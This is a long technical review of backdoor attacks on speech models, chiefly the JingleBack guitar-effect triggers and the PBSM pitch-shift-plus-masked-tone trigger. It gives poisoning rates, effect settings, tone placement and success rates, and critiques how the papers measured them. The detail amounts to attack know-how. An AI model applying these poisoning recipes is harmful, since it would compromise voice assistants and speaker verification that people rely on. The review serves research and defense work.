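# Audio backdoor triggers made by transforming speech: pitch, speed, rhythm, timbre and effects

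## Added sounds and transformations as backdoor triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a machine-learning model learns in training. It makes the model give an attacker's chosen output whenever the input has a certain property, called the trigger. The model works as its owner expects on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing rarely exposes the backdoor. The first triggers for speech systems were additive triggers, which are sounds mixed into a recording, such as a burst of noise or a tone. Since about 2022, researchers have also used transformation triggers, which change the speech itself by raising its pitch, slowing it down, giving it another person's voice or applying an audio effect to the whole recording. Some authors call these stylistic triggers.

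### How a backdoor enters a speech model

Speech models need large numbers of labelled recordings. *PBSM* (2022), a paper on pitch-based triggers, points out that most people who train wake-word detectors for phones and smart speakers rely on public datasets or third-party data. Someone who can slip altered recordings into that data can poison the model without having access to it.

Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, carried out such an attack with an added tone. They targeted a keyword spotter, a model that decides which word from a short fixed list a one-second clip contains. They used the public Speech Commands collection, with 30 words and 58,252 full-length clips. Suppose the attacker takes a clip of someone saying "down", mixes in a 21 kHz tone, which is too high for people to hear, and changes the label to "on". The attacker then does the same to a few dozen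 clips of other words. The developer trains the model on the whole collection, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. The spoken words in the altered clips don't help the model match the labels, because the words vary while the label is always "on". These clips all contain the tone, so the model learns to treat it as a sign of "on". Later, when someone says "down" and the attacker plays the tone, the model outputs "on".

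The attack needed very little poisoned data. With 80 altered clips, or 0.21% of the training data, the smaller convolutional network's accuracy on untouched clips fell from 87.58% to 87.47%. With 200 or more, even a 20-millisecond tone triggered the backdoor almost every time in both convolutional networks, though a recurrent network with an attention layer was harder to poison. Koffas and colleagues also put a poisoned model on an Android phone and manipulated it by playing the tone through loudspeakers.

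In general terms, the attacker takes P of the N training pairs (x, y), where x is a recording and y its label, and replaces each with (F(x), t). F applies the trigger, and t is the target label. The poisoning rate is P/N, as in *SpeechGuard* (2026), a paper on defending speech recognition.

Most researchers in this area assume that the attacker controls only a small share of the training data. The attacker does not know the model's architecture and cannot change the training procedure, but can apply the trigger to an input after deployment. Crowdsourced datasets make this control over training data plausible. A company that outsources its whole training run faces a stronger attacker, who could also alter the code or the finished model.

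The attack with the tone is dirty-label, meaning that the altered clips carry wrong labels. Anyone who listens to one will hear "down" but see the label "on". *Going in Style* (Koffas, Pajola and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Mozilla's Common Voice, where volunteers check recordings against their transcripts and could easily spot the mismatch. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only recordings that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. This makes the attack weaker, because a clip of "on" with a trigger still contains the word "on". The model can learn to predict the label from the word, so it is less likely to learn the trigger.

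### The systems under attack

Keyword spotting is the most common target, partly because experiments on it need few resources. Many papers call it "speech recognition", which can mislead readers who take this to mean turning speech into text. For example, *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a speech recognition model as one that predicts a category, and tests keyword spotting and emotion recognition.

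Speaker identification is the task of deciding which of a set of enrolled people is talking. Speaker verification is the related task of deciding whether a voice matches a claimed identity. The identification experiments in *GDBACK* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attack that alters the phase of speech, used 251 enrolled people. A speaker identifier relies almost entirely on differences between voices, which a keyword spotter should ignore. An attack that changes the voice therefore disturbs the evidence the speaker identifier needs, and some of the resulting errors would occur even without a backdoor.

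Transcription systems output a string of words instead of one label, so the attacker has to choose a target phrase or a particular change to the text. Audio language models take recorded sound, often with written instructions, and answer in free text. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on such models, attributes their vulnerability, like that of older systems, to developers' reliance on third-party datasets and ready-made models when data and computing power are scarce.

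### What a speaker produces and what the model receives

Speech begins with the vocal folds opening and closing at a rate called the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. Folds vibrating 115 times a second also produce harmonics at 230 Hz, 345 Hz and so on. The throat and mouth amplify some of these frequencies and damp others, depending on their shape. The amplified bands, called formants, distinguish one vowel from another. In a recording that the textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* analyses, the vowel of "she" has its lowest two formants near 540 and 2,581 Hz, and the vowel of "had" near 930 and 1,860 Hz. Formants also differ between people, and they account for much of timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and loudness.

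An attacker can alter the pitch and resonances of speech, separately or together. They can also change its loudness, or change its timing by lengthening or shortening syllables and pauses. Finally, they can alter its phase, which is the point each component wave has reached in its cycle at a given moment. People can miss quite large changes of phase.

Few speech models receive all of this. The usual processing cuts the recording into 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and computes the strength of each frequency in each window. It then pools the energies into bands spaced on the mel scale, which, like human hearing, is finer at low frequencies than at high ones. Taking the logarithms of these band energies gives a log mel spectrogram. A further step, the discrete cosine transform, turns each window's band values into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). Many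 systems keep only the first dozen coefficients, along with an energy value and measures of how each number changes over time.

| Property of the speech | Log mel spectrogram | First dozen MFCCs plus energy |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Partly kept, in the low bands | Mostly discarded |
| Vocal-tract resonances | Kept | Kept, in compact form |
| Timing | Kept, in steps of 10 ms | Kept, in steps of 10 ms |
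| Loudness | Kept | Kept in the energy value |
| Phase | Discarded within each window | Discarded within each window |

Aalto University's *Cepstrum and MFCC*, an online textbook chapter, explains that mel filtering smooths away the fine pattern of harmonics and with it the pitch. How much pitch is lost depends on the settings. With 40 bands spread up to 8 kHz, the mel formula puts neighbouring bands about 45 Hz apart at the bottom of the range and nearly 300 Hz apart around 4 kHz, so the harmonics of a 200 Hz voice remain separate in the lowest bands. If a system keeps all 40 cosine coefficients, the cosine transform is reversible and preserves all the information in the mel spectrogram.

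A pitch trigger can work on a model fed with MFCCs because a simple pitch shifter multiplies every frequency in the recording by the same factor, which moves the resonances, or formants, along with the fundamental. The model may not detect the pitch itself, but MFCCs preserve the shift in the formants.

Phase changes can also affect spectral features, even though these features discard phase within each window. Delaying one frequency band by ten milliseconds moves that band's energy into the next window, where it appears as a change in timing. The phase filter of Xiong and colleagues activates backdoors in two speaker models that take spectral features, although its effect is barely visible in a mel spectrogram.

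### x + e and S(x)

Koffas and colleagues, in *Going in Style*, put the difference between the two kinds of trigger into a pair of formulas. An additive trigger is

F(x) = x + e

where e is a fixed sound, the same for every recording. A transformation trigger is

F(x) = S(x)

where S is an operation that takes the recording as its input. They describe the contrast as one between something a sample has and something a sample is.

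This example uses two recordings of four values each. The additive trigger is e = (0, 1, 0, 1). The transformation S is a faint echo that adds half of each value to the next one.

| | Recording A | Recording B |
|---|---|---|
| Original x | (2, 4, 0, −2) | (4, −2, 2, 0) |
| x + e | (2, 5, 0, −1) | (4, −1, 2, 1) |
| Change made by adding e | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| S(x) | (2, 5, 2, −2) | (4, 0, 1, 1) |
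| Change made by S, or S(x) − x | (0, 1, 2, 0) | (0, 2, −1, 1) |

Adding a sound e to recordings A and B shifts both by the same vector, so anyone who discovers that vector can subtract it to recover both originals. An echo applies the same rule to A and B but changes them differently, so no single vector restores both. If the input x is silence, x + e is the trigger alone, while an echo of x is still silence. The Android experiment with the ultrasonic tone included a test in an otherwise silent room, which would make no sense for a transformation such as an echo.

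However, whether a trigger is an added sound or a transformation depends on how the audio is represented. Doubling a recording's amplitude transforms the waveform, because the signal it adds is the recording itself. In a log mel spectrogram, the same operation multiplies every energy by four, which adds ln 4 (about 1.39) to every value regardless of the speech, so it is an addition there, like a tone added to a waveform. A fixed tone control is nearly an addition too, because it adds roughly one constant per band. Changes of speed, pitch or voice do not simply add constants, because they move energy between bands or between windows.

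A transformation is also more likely than a strange inserted sound to resemble something already in the clean recordings. This is a problem because, for the backdoor to form cleanly, the trigger should occur in the training data only under the target label. Nobody's voice contains a 21 kHz pulse, but many people have low voices, so a "low voice" trigger would also occur in untouched clips of every class. Koffas and colleagues raised this point and chose effects unlikely to occur in the clean recordings.

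### Measuring a backdoor

Two numbers appear in nearly every paper. The success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label:

success rate = (inputs x with f(F(x)) = t) / (all inputs x tested)

where f is the backdoored model. Xiong and colleagues leave out recordings that belong to the target speaker anyway, and that is the sounder practice. In the ultrasonic study the calculation ran over the entire test set. With ten equally common words, an attack that did nothing whatever could then score close to 10%, because the clips of the target word would count as successes.

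Benign accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the backdoored model labels correctly. It means little unless compared with the accuracy of a model of the same design trained on clean data. Stealth, or how well the trigger escapes notice, is separate from benign accuracy, and *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) treats stealth and attack success as two dimensions.

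The false activation rate, which is how often the backdoor fires on speech to which no one has applied the trigger, is the figure most often missing. Researchers can estimate it by counting how many untriggered recordings from other classes get the target label and comparing that with the count for a clean model. Xiong and colleagues found that one backdoored model gave the target label to 0.20% of such recordings, or 2 in 1,000. Without the clean model's count, those may be ordinary mistakes, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on false activation for that test set.

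Benign accuracy can miss a trigger that fires on the normal speech of a small group. If a pitch trigger fired every time a particular group of high-voiced people spoke, the device would be useless to them. But if they supplied 1% of the test clips, benign accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point. Few evaluators would notice that drop, since clean copies of the small network in the ultrasonic study varied by about half a point between training runs.

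Additive triggers can also fire by accident. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2026) used everyday sounds as triggers and reached a success rate near 100% with 5% of the training samples poisoned. The same sounds activate the backdoor when they occur naturally. Xin and colleagues count this as extra harm, which is fair if the attacker only wants disruption, but it is a defect for an attacker who wants to control when the model fails. The success rate does not measure how often these accidental activations happen.

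A high success rate does not by itself show that the backdoor caused the misclassifications. Heavy processing can make speech hard for any model to recognise, and in *Going in Style* two of the effects led unpoisoned models to misclassify about 70% of clips on average. Most such errors will be spread across the wrong labels, though not necessarily evenly. The proper control is to run the transformed recordings through a clean model and count how many it assigns to the target label. Only the excess over that count can be attributed to the backdoor.

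### From inserted sounds to altered speech

Early audio backdoors adapted an idea from image research, where a typical trigger was a small patch of pixels pasted into a picture. Attackers added background noise, a random sequence of values or a quiet single-frequency sound to speech. All of these triggers were audible, and Yao and colleagues write that a louder trigger works more often but is easier to notice.

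Listeners can't hear an ultrasonic trigger, but it needs a high sampling rate. Recording a 21 kHz tone takes a rate above 42 kHz, while speech systems commonly run at 16 kHz, and the researchers had to convert the whole dataset to 44.1 kHz to insert their trigger. Triggers that change the speech itself stay within the frequencies that every system records. *PBSM* describes this independence from the sampling rate as an advantage of pitch-based triggers.

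Triggers based on guitar effects and raised pitch appeared in 2022. Voice conversion, which keeps the words but replaces the voice, followed soon after. Later triggers used rhythm, emotional tone, speaking speed and phase. Such triggers are appealing partly because they are hard to notice. Keyword datasets contain many speakers whose pitch and timbre vary widely, so one more unusual voice attracts little attention, as Yao and colleagues observe. Because of this variety, some unmodified voices may also resemble the trigger.

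## Guitar effects as triggers: the JingleBack experiments

*Going in Style* introduced JingleBack, an attack that uses electric guitar effects as backdoor triggers. The attacker runs recorded words through an effect such as chorus or distortion, and the model learns to output one chosen word whenever speech carries that effect. Koffas and colleagues first released the work in 2022 and published it at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, in June 2023.

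Researchers had already used style as a trigger for images and text. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation*, backdoored language models by paraphrasing sentences into a chosen writing style. That attack needs a trained model to rewrite the text, while guitar effects need only ordinary audio software. Koffas and colleagues used Pedalboard, an open-source library that, according to Spotify's *Introducing Pedalboard*, installs with one command.

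### Seven effects, six styles

Pitch shifting raises a recording's pitch without changing its length. A shift of n semitones turns a frequency f into

f × 2^(n/12)

JingleBack raises pitch by ten semitones, which multiplies frequency by about 1.78 and takes a voice from 115 Hz to 205 Hz. Koffas and colleagues mistakenly print the factor as e^(n/12). Twelve semitones make an octave and should double the frequency, but the printed formula would multiply it by 2.72. For ten semitones, it would give a factor of 2.30, which is actually a shift of more than 14 semitones. The error probably didn't affect the experiments, because the library does the shifting.

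A simple pitch shifter raises the formants by the same factor as the pitch. A formant at 500 Hz moves to about 891 Hz and one at 2,000 Hz to about 3,564 Hz, so a vowel's lowest formant can end up where a different vowel normally has it. A keyword spotter that has learned to tell words apart by their formants will be less accurate on such clips.

Distortion flattens the peaks of the waveform, as an overdriven amplifier does. Koffas and colleagues write it as β·tanh(S(t)), where S(t) is the signal at time t and β is a boost. The tanh function leaves small values almost unchanged and squeezes large ones towards 1 or −1. With β outside the function, the boost would only make the result louder, but distortion effects normally boost the signal before squeezing it, as in tanh(β·S(t)). With a boost of 30 dB, β is about 31.6, so 0.01 becomes 0.31 and 0.1 becomes almost 1. A tenfold difference in amplitude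 shrinks to about threefold, and the flattened peaks add harmonics that were not in the original speech.

Chorus imitates several musicians playing the same part slightly out of time and out of tune. It adds a delayed copy to the original signal S(t), giving S(t) + α·S(t − d), where d is the delay and α sets the strength of the copy. With a 10-millisecond delay, the copy reinforces frequencies that complete a whole number of cycles in that time, such as 100 and 200 Hz, and weakens those halfway between. In practice the delay drifts a little, which puts the copy slightly out of tune.

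Reverb imitates sound reflecting off surfaces. JingleBack uses an artificial reverb called Freeverb, whereas some later attacks use the measured echo of a real room. Freeverb feeds the signal into eight parallel comb filters, each of which produces a series of echoes. It then passes the combined echoes through four all-pass filters in a row. An all-pass filter keeps every frequency at the same strength but delays some more than others, which blurs the separate echoes into a continuous tail.

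Gain multiplies the whole signal by a constant. A gain of 12 dB makes the sample values about four times larger and adds about 2.76 to every value in a log mel spectrogram. The cosine transform puts that added constant into a single MFCC, the one that reflects overall energy. Wang, Chen and colleagues explain in *STEP* (2026), a paper on detecting triggered inputs, that audio models routinely normalise each recording, which cancels any change in volume. Gain alone would therefore be a fragile trigger, but JingleBack always combines it with other effects.

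The ladder filter comes from Robert Moog's work on synthesisers. JingleBack uses a high-pass version, which removes low frequencies. The last effect, the phaser, blocks certain frequencies, uses a slow oscillator to shift which ones are blocked, and mixes the result with the original to produce a soft sweeping sound.

Koffas and colleagues built six styles from these effects, choosing settings that would limit the damage to the recordings:

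| Style | Effects, in the order applied |
|---|---|
| 0 | Pitch raised by 10 semitones |
| 1 | Distortion (30 dB) |
| 2 | Chorus (10 ms delay) |
| 3 | Pitch raised by 10 semitones, distortion (20 dB), chorus (8 ms delay) |
| 4 | Chorus (15 ms delay), distortion (20 dB), reverb |
| 5 | Gain (12 dB), high-pass ladder filter, phaser |

All of these effects have to be applied to the speech itself. An attacker can play an ultrasonic tone in a room while the owner of a device is talking, but can't raise the pitch of the owner's voice before it reaches the microphone. To use JingleBack, the attacker has to process a recording, then submit the result as a file or play it through a loudspeaker.

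### Can a model learn a style?

To assess the attack's feasibility, Koffas and colleagues ask whether the model can learn to recognise that a style is present and whether it can learn to associate that style with the target label.

The JingleBack paper cites earlier research as evidence that networks can recognize style. Image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, so they label a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin as an elephant. Other researchers had built networks that transfer the style of one sound to another or convert one voice into another, which suggests that networks can represent style in audio too. This evidence is only indirect, because a network that picks up texture in photographs might still miss a chorus effect in MFCCs.

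A model can learn to associate the style with a label only if the style is rare in clean data. Suppose a training set has 37,000 clips of 30 equally common words, and the attacker adds a style to 37 clips and labels them all "yes". If no clean clip has that style, every clip with it is labeled "yes". But if 5% of the clean clips, or 1,850, already have it, about 62 of those are clips of "yes", so only 99 of the 1,887 clips with the style, or about 5%, are labeled "yes". The style is then only a weak sign of "yes". Poisoning 1% of the clips instead of 0.1% would raise the figure to about 19%.

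Koffas and colleagues assumed that their effects would be rare in the training data. That assumption seems safe for a phaser, but less so for distortion or reverb, since people record themselves with overloaded microphones and in echoing rooms. Natural voices could also come close to some pitch triggers.

### The experiments

Koffas and colleagues tested the styles on the 30-word version of Speech Commands, with "yes" as the target. They used 64% of the clips for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. The three models took MFCCs computed from 40 mel bands as input. Two of the models were convolutional networks, one small and one large, which detect local patterns in the features. The third was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the windows in order and retains information from earlier ones.

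The JingleBack experiments altered at most 1% of the training data. Six styles, three networks, three poisoning rates and two kinds of poisoning (dirty-label and clean-label) give 108 combinations. The experiments trained four models for each combination, 432 poisoned models in total, and 12 clean models for comparison.

The poisoned models worked almost as well as the clean ones on ordinary speech, as measured by F1-score, which penalises both missed words and false detections. Clean models averaged 93.8 for the large convolutional network, 87.2 for the small one and 90.8 for the LSTM. Poisoning lowered the score by 0.24 points on average, but 23 of the 432 models lost more than two points, and the worst lost 4.87. An owner with a clean model to compare against might notice a drop of that size, but most owners would not have one.

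The attack's success rate reached up to 96%. With dirty labels, every style worked to some degree, and success generally rose with the poisoning rate. Altering 0.1% of the training data, about 40 clips, raised the success rate above 50% in four cases: styles 2 and 3 on the large convolutional network, and style 5 on both convolutional networks. The large network was the most accurate of the three on clean speech and the easiest to backdoor. Koffas and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's vulnerability depends on its ability to learn.

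With clean labels, only styles 3 and 5 were effective. Koffas and colleagues explain the weaker results by how far the poisoned clips lie from the clean clips of the target class. A distorted "down" lies far from the clean "yes" clips, which makes the effect easy to learn, but a distorted "yes" may still lie close to them.

Clean-label poisoning is also harder than a rate of 1% makes it seem, because all the altered clips must come from the target class. With 30 equally common words, that class makes up about 3.3% of the data, so an attacker who alters 1% of the training set alters about 30% of the "yes" recordings. Contributing that large a share of one word's recordings to a crowdsourced dataset is harder than slipping in a few dozen clips.

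Stacking effects did not reliably improve the attack. Style 3, which combines pitch shifting, distortion and chorus, always outperformed distortion alone (style 1). But a plain pitch shift (style 0) beat the three effects of style 4 when the labels were clean. Koffas and colleagues suggest that the attack's success depends on how much the transformation changes the features the model receives. Pitch shifting rearranges the frequencies from which MFCCs are computed, so it can change the MFCCs more than a longer chain of milder effects.

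### What listeners could still recognise

A trigger that ruins the recording is of limited use, since people who check the dataset may throw the clip out. Koffas and colleagues therefore asked listeners to identify the words. Listeners recognised 95% of the untouched clips and a smaller share of the clips transformed with each style. The table compares their results with the share of transformed clips that unpoisoned models got wrong.

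| Style | Recognised by listeners | Misclassified by clean large CNN | Misclassified by clean small CNN | Misclassified by clean LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 81.2% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| 1 | 80% | 31.0% | 49.1% | 42.7% |
| 2 | 89% | 15.8% | 24.4% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 45% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 86.1% |
| 4 | 86% | 28.5% | 45.4% | 41.3% |
| 5 | 86% | 42.8% | 70.2% | 50.7% |

Style 3 is one of the two styles that work with clean labels, but listeners could identify fewer than half of its clips. This weakens the main advantage of clean-label poisoning, which is that the recording and its label agree. A volunteer who can't make out the word can't confirm the label, and may well reject the clip. Style 5, the other style that works with clean labels, is the better choice for an attacker because listeners recognised 86% of its clips. Style 2 damaged the speech least, but it needs dirty labels, and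 wrong labels are easy to spot when the speech is this clear.

The recognition scores measure how well words can still be recognised after the effect is applied. They are weak evidence that the trigger would go unnoticed, because someone can understand "yes" through a phaser and still hear the sweeping sound.

### Wrong answers and the attacker's answer

The clean models in the table were trained without poisoned clips, yet styles 0 and 3 made every one of them fail on more than three-quarters of the recordings. Causing errors by changing only the input is called evasion. An attacker who only wants a voice-controlled device to stop working can use evasion, without altering the training data. A backdoor is worth the extra effort only if it makes the model give the particular answer the attacker wants.

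These error rates make some of the success rates harder to interpret. Suppose a clean model misclassifies 84% of the clips in style 3. If the errors were spread evenly over the 29 wrong words, the model would label about 3% of the clips "yes". But if heavily processed speech resembled "yes" to the model, the figure could be far higher.

The clean large network misclassified only 15.8% of the style 2 clips. Even if it had labelled all of those "yes", its errors could not explain a success rate above 50%, so the backdoor must account for most of it. This reasoning does not work for style 3, because the clean model made enough errors there that they could explain a success rate of 50% or even 80%.

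Other results make that explanation unlikely for the heavier styles too. Clean models misclassified around 80% of the clips in style 0, yet clean-label poisoning with that style was not effective. If the models had labelled most of those misclassified clips "yes", the attack would have seemed to succeed. Success also rose as the attacker poisoned more clips, whereas errors caused by the effect alone should have stayed about the same.

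### Other data, and attempts to remove the backdoor

Koffas and colleagues also tested JingleBack outside Speech Commands. They report success rates of 41.4% and 77.4% on TIMIT, a collection of read American English sentences, and of 89.9% and 99.5% on a task with five speakers. A given success rate is less impressive on the five-speaker task than on the keyword task. If errors were spread evenly over the wrong answers, they would hit the target a quarter of the time with five speakers, compared with about 3% of the time with 30 keywords.

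Other groups have since reproduced the attack with much more poisoned data. Wang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training set of a speaker recognition model and reached a success rate of 97.0%. They describe the trigger as convolution with a music jingle, which filters the speech through a short piece of music. Convolution can't shift pitch or produce distortion, so this may be a different transformation with the same name. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for backdoor defenses, included the guitar-effect attack at a poisoning rate of 10%. The attack succeeded 93.6% of the time on a 35-word version of Speech Commands, with clips of the target word excluded from the test.

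Koffas and colleagues did not test any defenses. They suggested that triggers that vary from one recording to the next might get past existing countermeasures, but left this to future work. Three of them later co-wrote *EmoBack* (Schoof, Koffas and colleagues, 2024), which tested defenses against a trigger based on emotional speech.

One result from Yu and colleagues shows why it is necessary to measure how often a model answers wrongly separately from how often it gives the attacker's answer. They tried to repair a model backdoored with guitar effects by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on clean data. The attack's success rate fell from 93.6% to 1.6%, and accuracy on ordinary clips stayed at about 91%. The repair worked by these usual measures, but the model classified only 16.9% of the triggered clips correctly. The unpoisoned models in *Going in Style* scored in the same range,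 classifying between 14% and 23% of clips correctly under styles 0 and 3.

When Yu and colleagues blended a fixed sound into the clip as the trigger, the same fine-tuning brought accuracy on triggered clips back to 84.6%. With another additive trigger in the benchmark, accuracy was only 7.7%, so added sounds don't always leave the word this easy to recover. With the guitar effects, fine-tuning removed the attacker's control over the answer, but anyone who applied the effects could still make the model fail on most clips.

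## Raised pitch combined with a hidden tone

Pitch boosting and sound masking (PBSM) raises the pitch of a clip by five semitones and adds a short high tone next to its loudest part. Cai, Zhang and colleagues introduced the attack in *PBSM* and extended it in *Toward Stealthy Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (2024), which also presents a voice-conversion attack. PBSM's pitch shift is half that of JingleBack, an attack from the same period whose ten-semitone shift changed speech so much that unpoisoned models misclassified most of the clips.

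### How the trigger works

The attacker first raises the pitch of the whole clip by five semitones, a factor of about 1.33, so a voice at 115 Hz rises to 154 Hz. In *PBSM*, Cai and colleagues chose five semitones after trying the attack and listening to the results. A larger shift makes the trigger more effective but distorts the speech more.

The attacker then finds the loudest stretch of the pitch-raised clip by sliding a window along it and adding up the strength of the sound inside. The window is at least 200 milliseconds long in the 2022 paper and 100 milliseconds in the 2024 one. The attacker places the tone directly after the loudest window. In the 2022 version, if that window reaches the end of the clip, the tone goes just before it instead.

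In the notation used for the two kinds of trigger, this is

F(x) = S(x) + e, with e starting at time T

where S is the pitch shift, e is the tone and T is the end of the loudest window in S(x). PBSM is therefore a hybrid, because S transforms the recording and e is an added sound.

T differs between clips because people say different words at different moments. If the vowel of "yes" is loudest between 200 and 300 milliseconds in one clip, the tone starts at 300. If the vowel of "stop" is loudest between 500 and 600 milliseconds in another, the tone starts at 600. Cai and colleagues argue that changing the start time defeats detectors that look for a piece of audio shared by the poisoned clips. It would defeat a detector that compares clips at the same instant, but the tone itself doesn't change, so a search that allows for different positions could still find it.

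Neither paper prints the pitch shift correctly. The 2022 algorithm adds 5 to each frequency, and the 2024 formula multiplies the strength of each frequency component by 1.33, which would make the clip louder without raising its pitch. Anyone rebuilding the attack from the printed steps would have to correct these errors, though the surrounding text makes the intention clear and the 2024 paper links to code.

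### Why loud speech can hide a tone

Masking happens when one sound raises the level that another must reach before people can hear it. The ear responds roughly to the total energy in each narrow band of frequencies. Suppose speech fills one band at 70 decibels and a 50-decibel tone is in the same band. The total is 70.04 decibels, and listeners generally need a change of around one decibel to notice a difference. In a pause with only 30 decibels of background noise, the same tone would raise the level by 20 decibels and be obvious.

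How well the tone is hidden also depends on its frequency and timing. Most of a vowel's energy is at low frequencies, so the vowel hides a tone near those frequencies better than a much higher one. A loud sound keeps masking other sounds for perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after it stops but masks very little of what comes before it, so a tone is better hidden just after the loudest window than just before it.

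Cai and colleagues do not give the tone's frequency, exact length or level, so it is hard to say how well masking should work for PBSM. The 2022 paper describes the tone as a "high-amplitude" signal lasting milliseconds, but also explains that a masking sound usually has more power than the sound it hides. The claim that the tone is inaudible therefore depends on listening tests.

### Success on keywords and other tasks

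The experiments in *PBSM* used 23,682 clips of ten words from Speech Commands and three networks that took log mel spectrograms as input. One was convolutional, one added an LSTM to the convolutional layers, and the third was ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional design from image recognition. Poisoning about 210 clips, less than 1% of the training data, gave an average attack success rate close to 90%. Benign accuracy changed by 0.64 percentage points on average.

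The 2024 paper tested ResNet-18, an LSTM, and two newer transformer-based networks, KWT and EAT. The attacker poisoned 1% of the data, with "left" as the target word. A preprint of that paper, *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (2023), gives success rates from 90.1% to 95.8% with ten words and from 92.5% to 96.6% with thirty. Benign accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points.

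The published version adds two speaker identification tasks, one with 40 people from LibriSpeech, a set of read audiobooks, and one with 50 from VoxCeleb1, a set of interviews and other media recordings. Cai and colleagues report success rates of 95% on both. The LibriSpeech set had only 2,703 clips, so poisoning 1% means altering at most 27. In *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025) object that the attack's tests relied on short, fixed commands. The speaker identification tests only partly address this objection, because Cai and colleagues trimmed every recording to one second.

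Other groups have found that PBSM also works on longer speech and other tasks. Yao and colleagues compared their rhythm attack with PBSM on emotion recognition. PBSM had success rates between 93.5% and 99.7%, with 350 to 450 poisoned clips.

Cai and colleagues also tried a version in which the wrong answer depends on the original word. They numbered the ten words and trained ResNet-18 to output the next word on the list whenever the trigger was present. This required a poisoning rate of 15%, and the success rate ranged from 84.1% for "go" to 96.3% for "on". To output the next word, the model has to recognise the original one, so a model trained on such clips can still tell the words apart after the pitch shift and the added tone.

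### Separating the pitch from the tone

The preprint includes an ablation in which Cai and colleagues removed the tone to see what raised pitch achieves alone. They trained models on clips with raised pitch and tested them with the same pitch shift. The table shows success rates on the ten-word task, with the full trigger in the last column.

| Network | +1 semitone | +3 semitones | +5 semitones | +7 semitones | +5 semitones and tone |
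|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.1% | 70.6% | 80.7% | 86.1% | 92.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 33.6% | 69.7% | 85.7% | 89.4% | 95.8% |
| KWT | 38.2% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 94.4% |
| EAT | 37.9% | 46.2% | 73.1% | 81.6% | 90.1% |

A five-semitone shift therefore works as a trigger without the tone, though the tone adds 10 to 17 points. Five semitones with the tone also worked better than seven without it on every network. The lowest figure, 5.1%, suggests that the test excluded clips of the word "left", since with them even a useless trigger would have scored about 10%.

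*PBSM* also tests the third condition, a tone without raised pitch. The tone worked well on the plain convolutional network but was almost useless against the one with an LSTM when less than 1% of the data was poisoned. Raised pitch alone did better than the tone on the LSTM network and worse on the plain one. Cai and colleagues explain that convolutional layers pick up local patterns such as a brief tone, while an LSTM follows the whole sequence, and the pitch shift changes all of it. ResNet-18 averages its features over the clip in one of its last layers, which dilutes a brief tone. On that network, raised pitch alone did about as well as the full trigger at low poisoning rates, and adding the tone helped only when the attacker poisoned more clips.

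To imitate a filter that removes the tone, Cai and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 models trained on the full trigger using clips with raised pitch only. The success rate fell from 95.8% to 65.0% with ten words and from 96.6% to 70.6% with thirty. But the model trained on raised pitch alone reached 85.7% on the ten-word task. A model trained with both cues seems to depend partly on the tone and so learn the pitch shift less well. The preprint gives no figures for these models on clips with the tone at normal pitch, so it is unclear how often the tone alone would activate the backdoor.

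These experiments separate the tone from the pitch shift, but they don't isolate pitch, because the shift also moves the formants and pitch-shifting software can leave faint traces, such as smeared consonants. The one-semitone results suggest that the models were using more than pitch. A one-semitone shift raises a 200 Hz voice to 212 Hz, an ordinary pitch that would also occur in clean clips of all ten words, yet the trigger worked more than a third of the time on three of the four networks.

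One check would be to raise a clip by five semitones and then lower it again, which would restore the pitch and formants but keep the processing traces. Another would be to test the backdoored model on people with naturally high voices. Neither of the Cai group's PBSM papers reports such a test or a false activation rate. The ablation therefore shows that software-raised pitch can serve as a trigger, but not that a naturally high voice would activate the backdoor.

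### Correct labels and loudspeakers

With clean labels, PBSM succeeded 81% of the time on average across the four networks, but it needed much more poisoned data. Cai and colleagues altered 9% of the whole dataset, all from the target class. With ten words in the dataset, that was around nine in ten recordings of "left". A company that supplies the whole dataset could do this.

Cai and colleagues also played triggered clips through computer speakers and recorded them on a smartphone half a metre away. The success rate averaged 53%, compared with 80% for their voice-conversion attack under the same conditions. They attribute the lower rate to the phone, which may not have captured the high tone well. This is plausible, because removing the tone in the earlier test lowered the success rate on ResNet-18 by about 30 points. However, if the clips kept the dataset's 16 kHz sampling rate, the tone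 must have been below 8 kHz, which phones normally record. Testing the pitch shift alone, or measuring the tone in the phone's recordings, would help show whether the phone lost the tone or whether the room also weakened the pitch cue.

### Do the clips sound natural?

In the 2022 study, 20 volunteers each heard 20 triggered clips. 95% of the volunteers found the clips natural and intelligible, and none noticed the tone. For the preprint, ten people judged whether five clips per attack sounded natural. They accepted the PBSM clips in 49 of 50 judgements (98%) and none of the JingleBack clips. The published version used a panel of 30 and reports a figure near 100% for PBSM.

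Researchers working on rival attacks came to a different conclusion. *EmoAttack* (2024), which uses emotional speech as its trigger, reports that PBSM lowered listeners' ratings of speech quality. *SPBA* (2025) reports a similar result from ten listeners in nearly the same words, so the two reports may not be independent.

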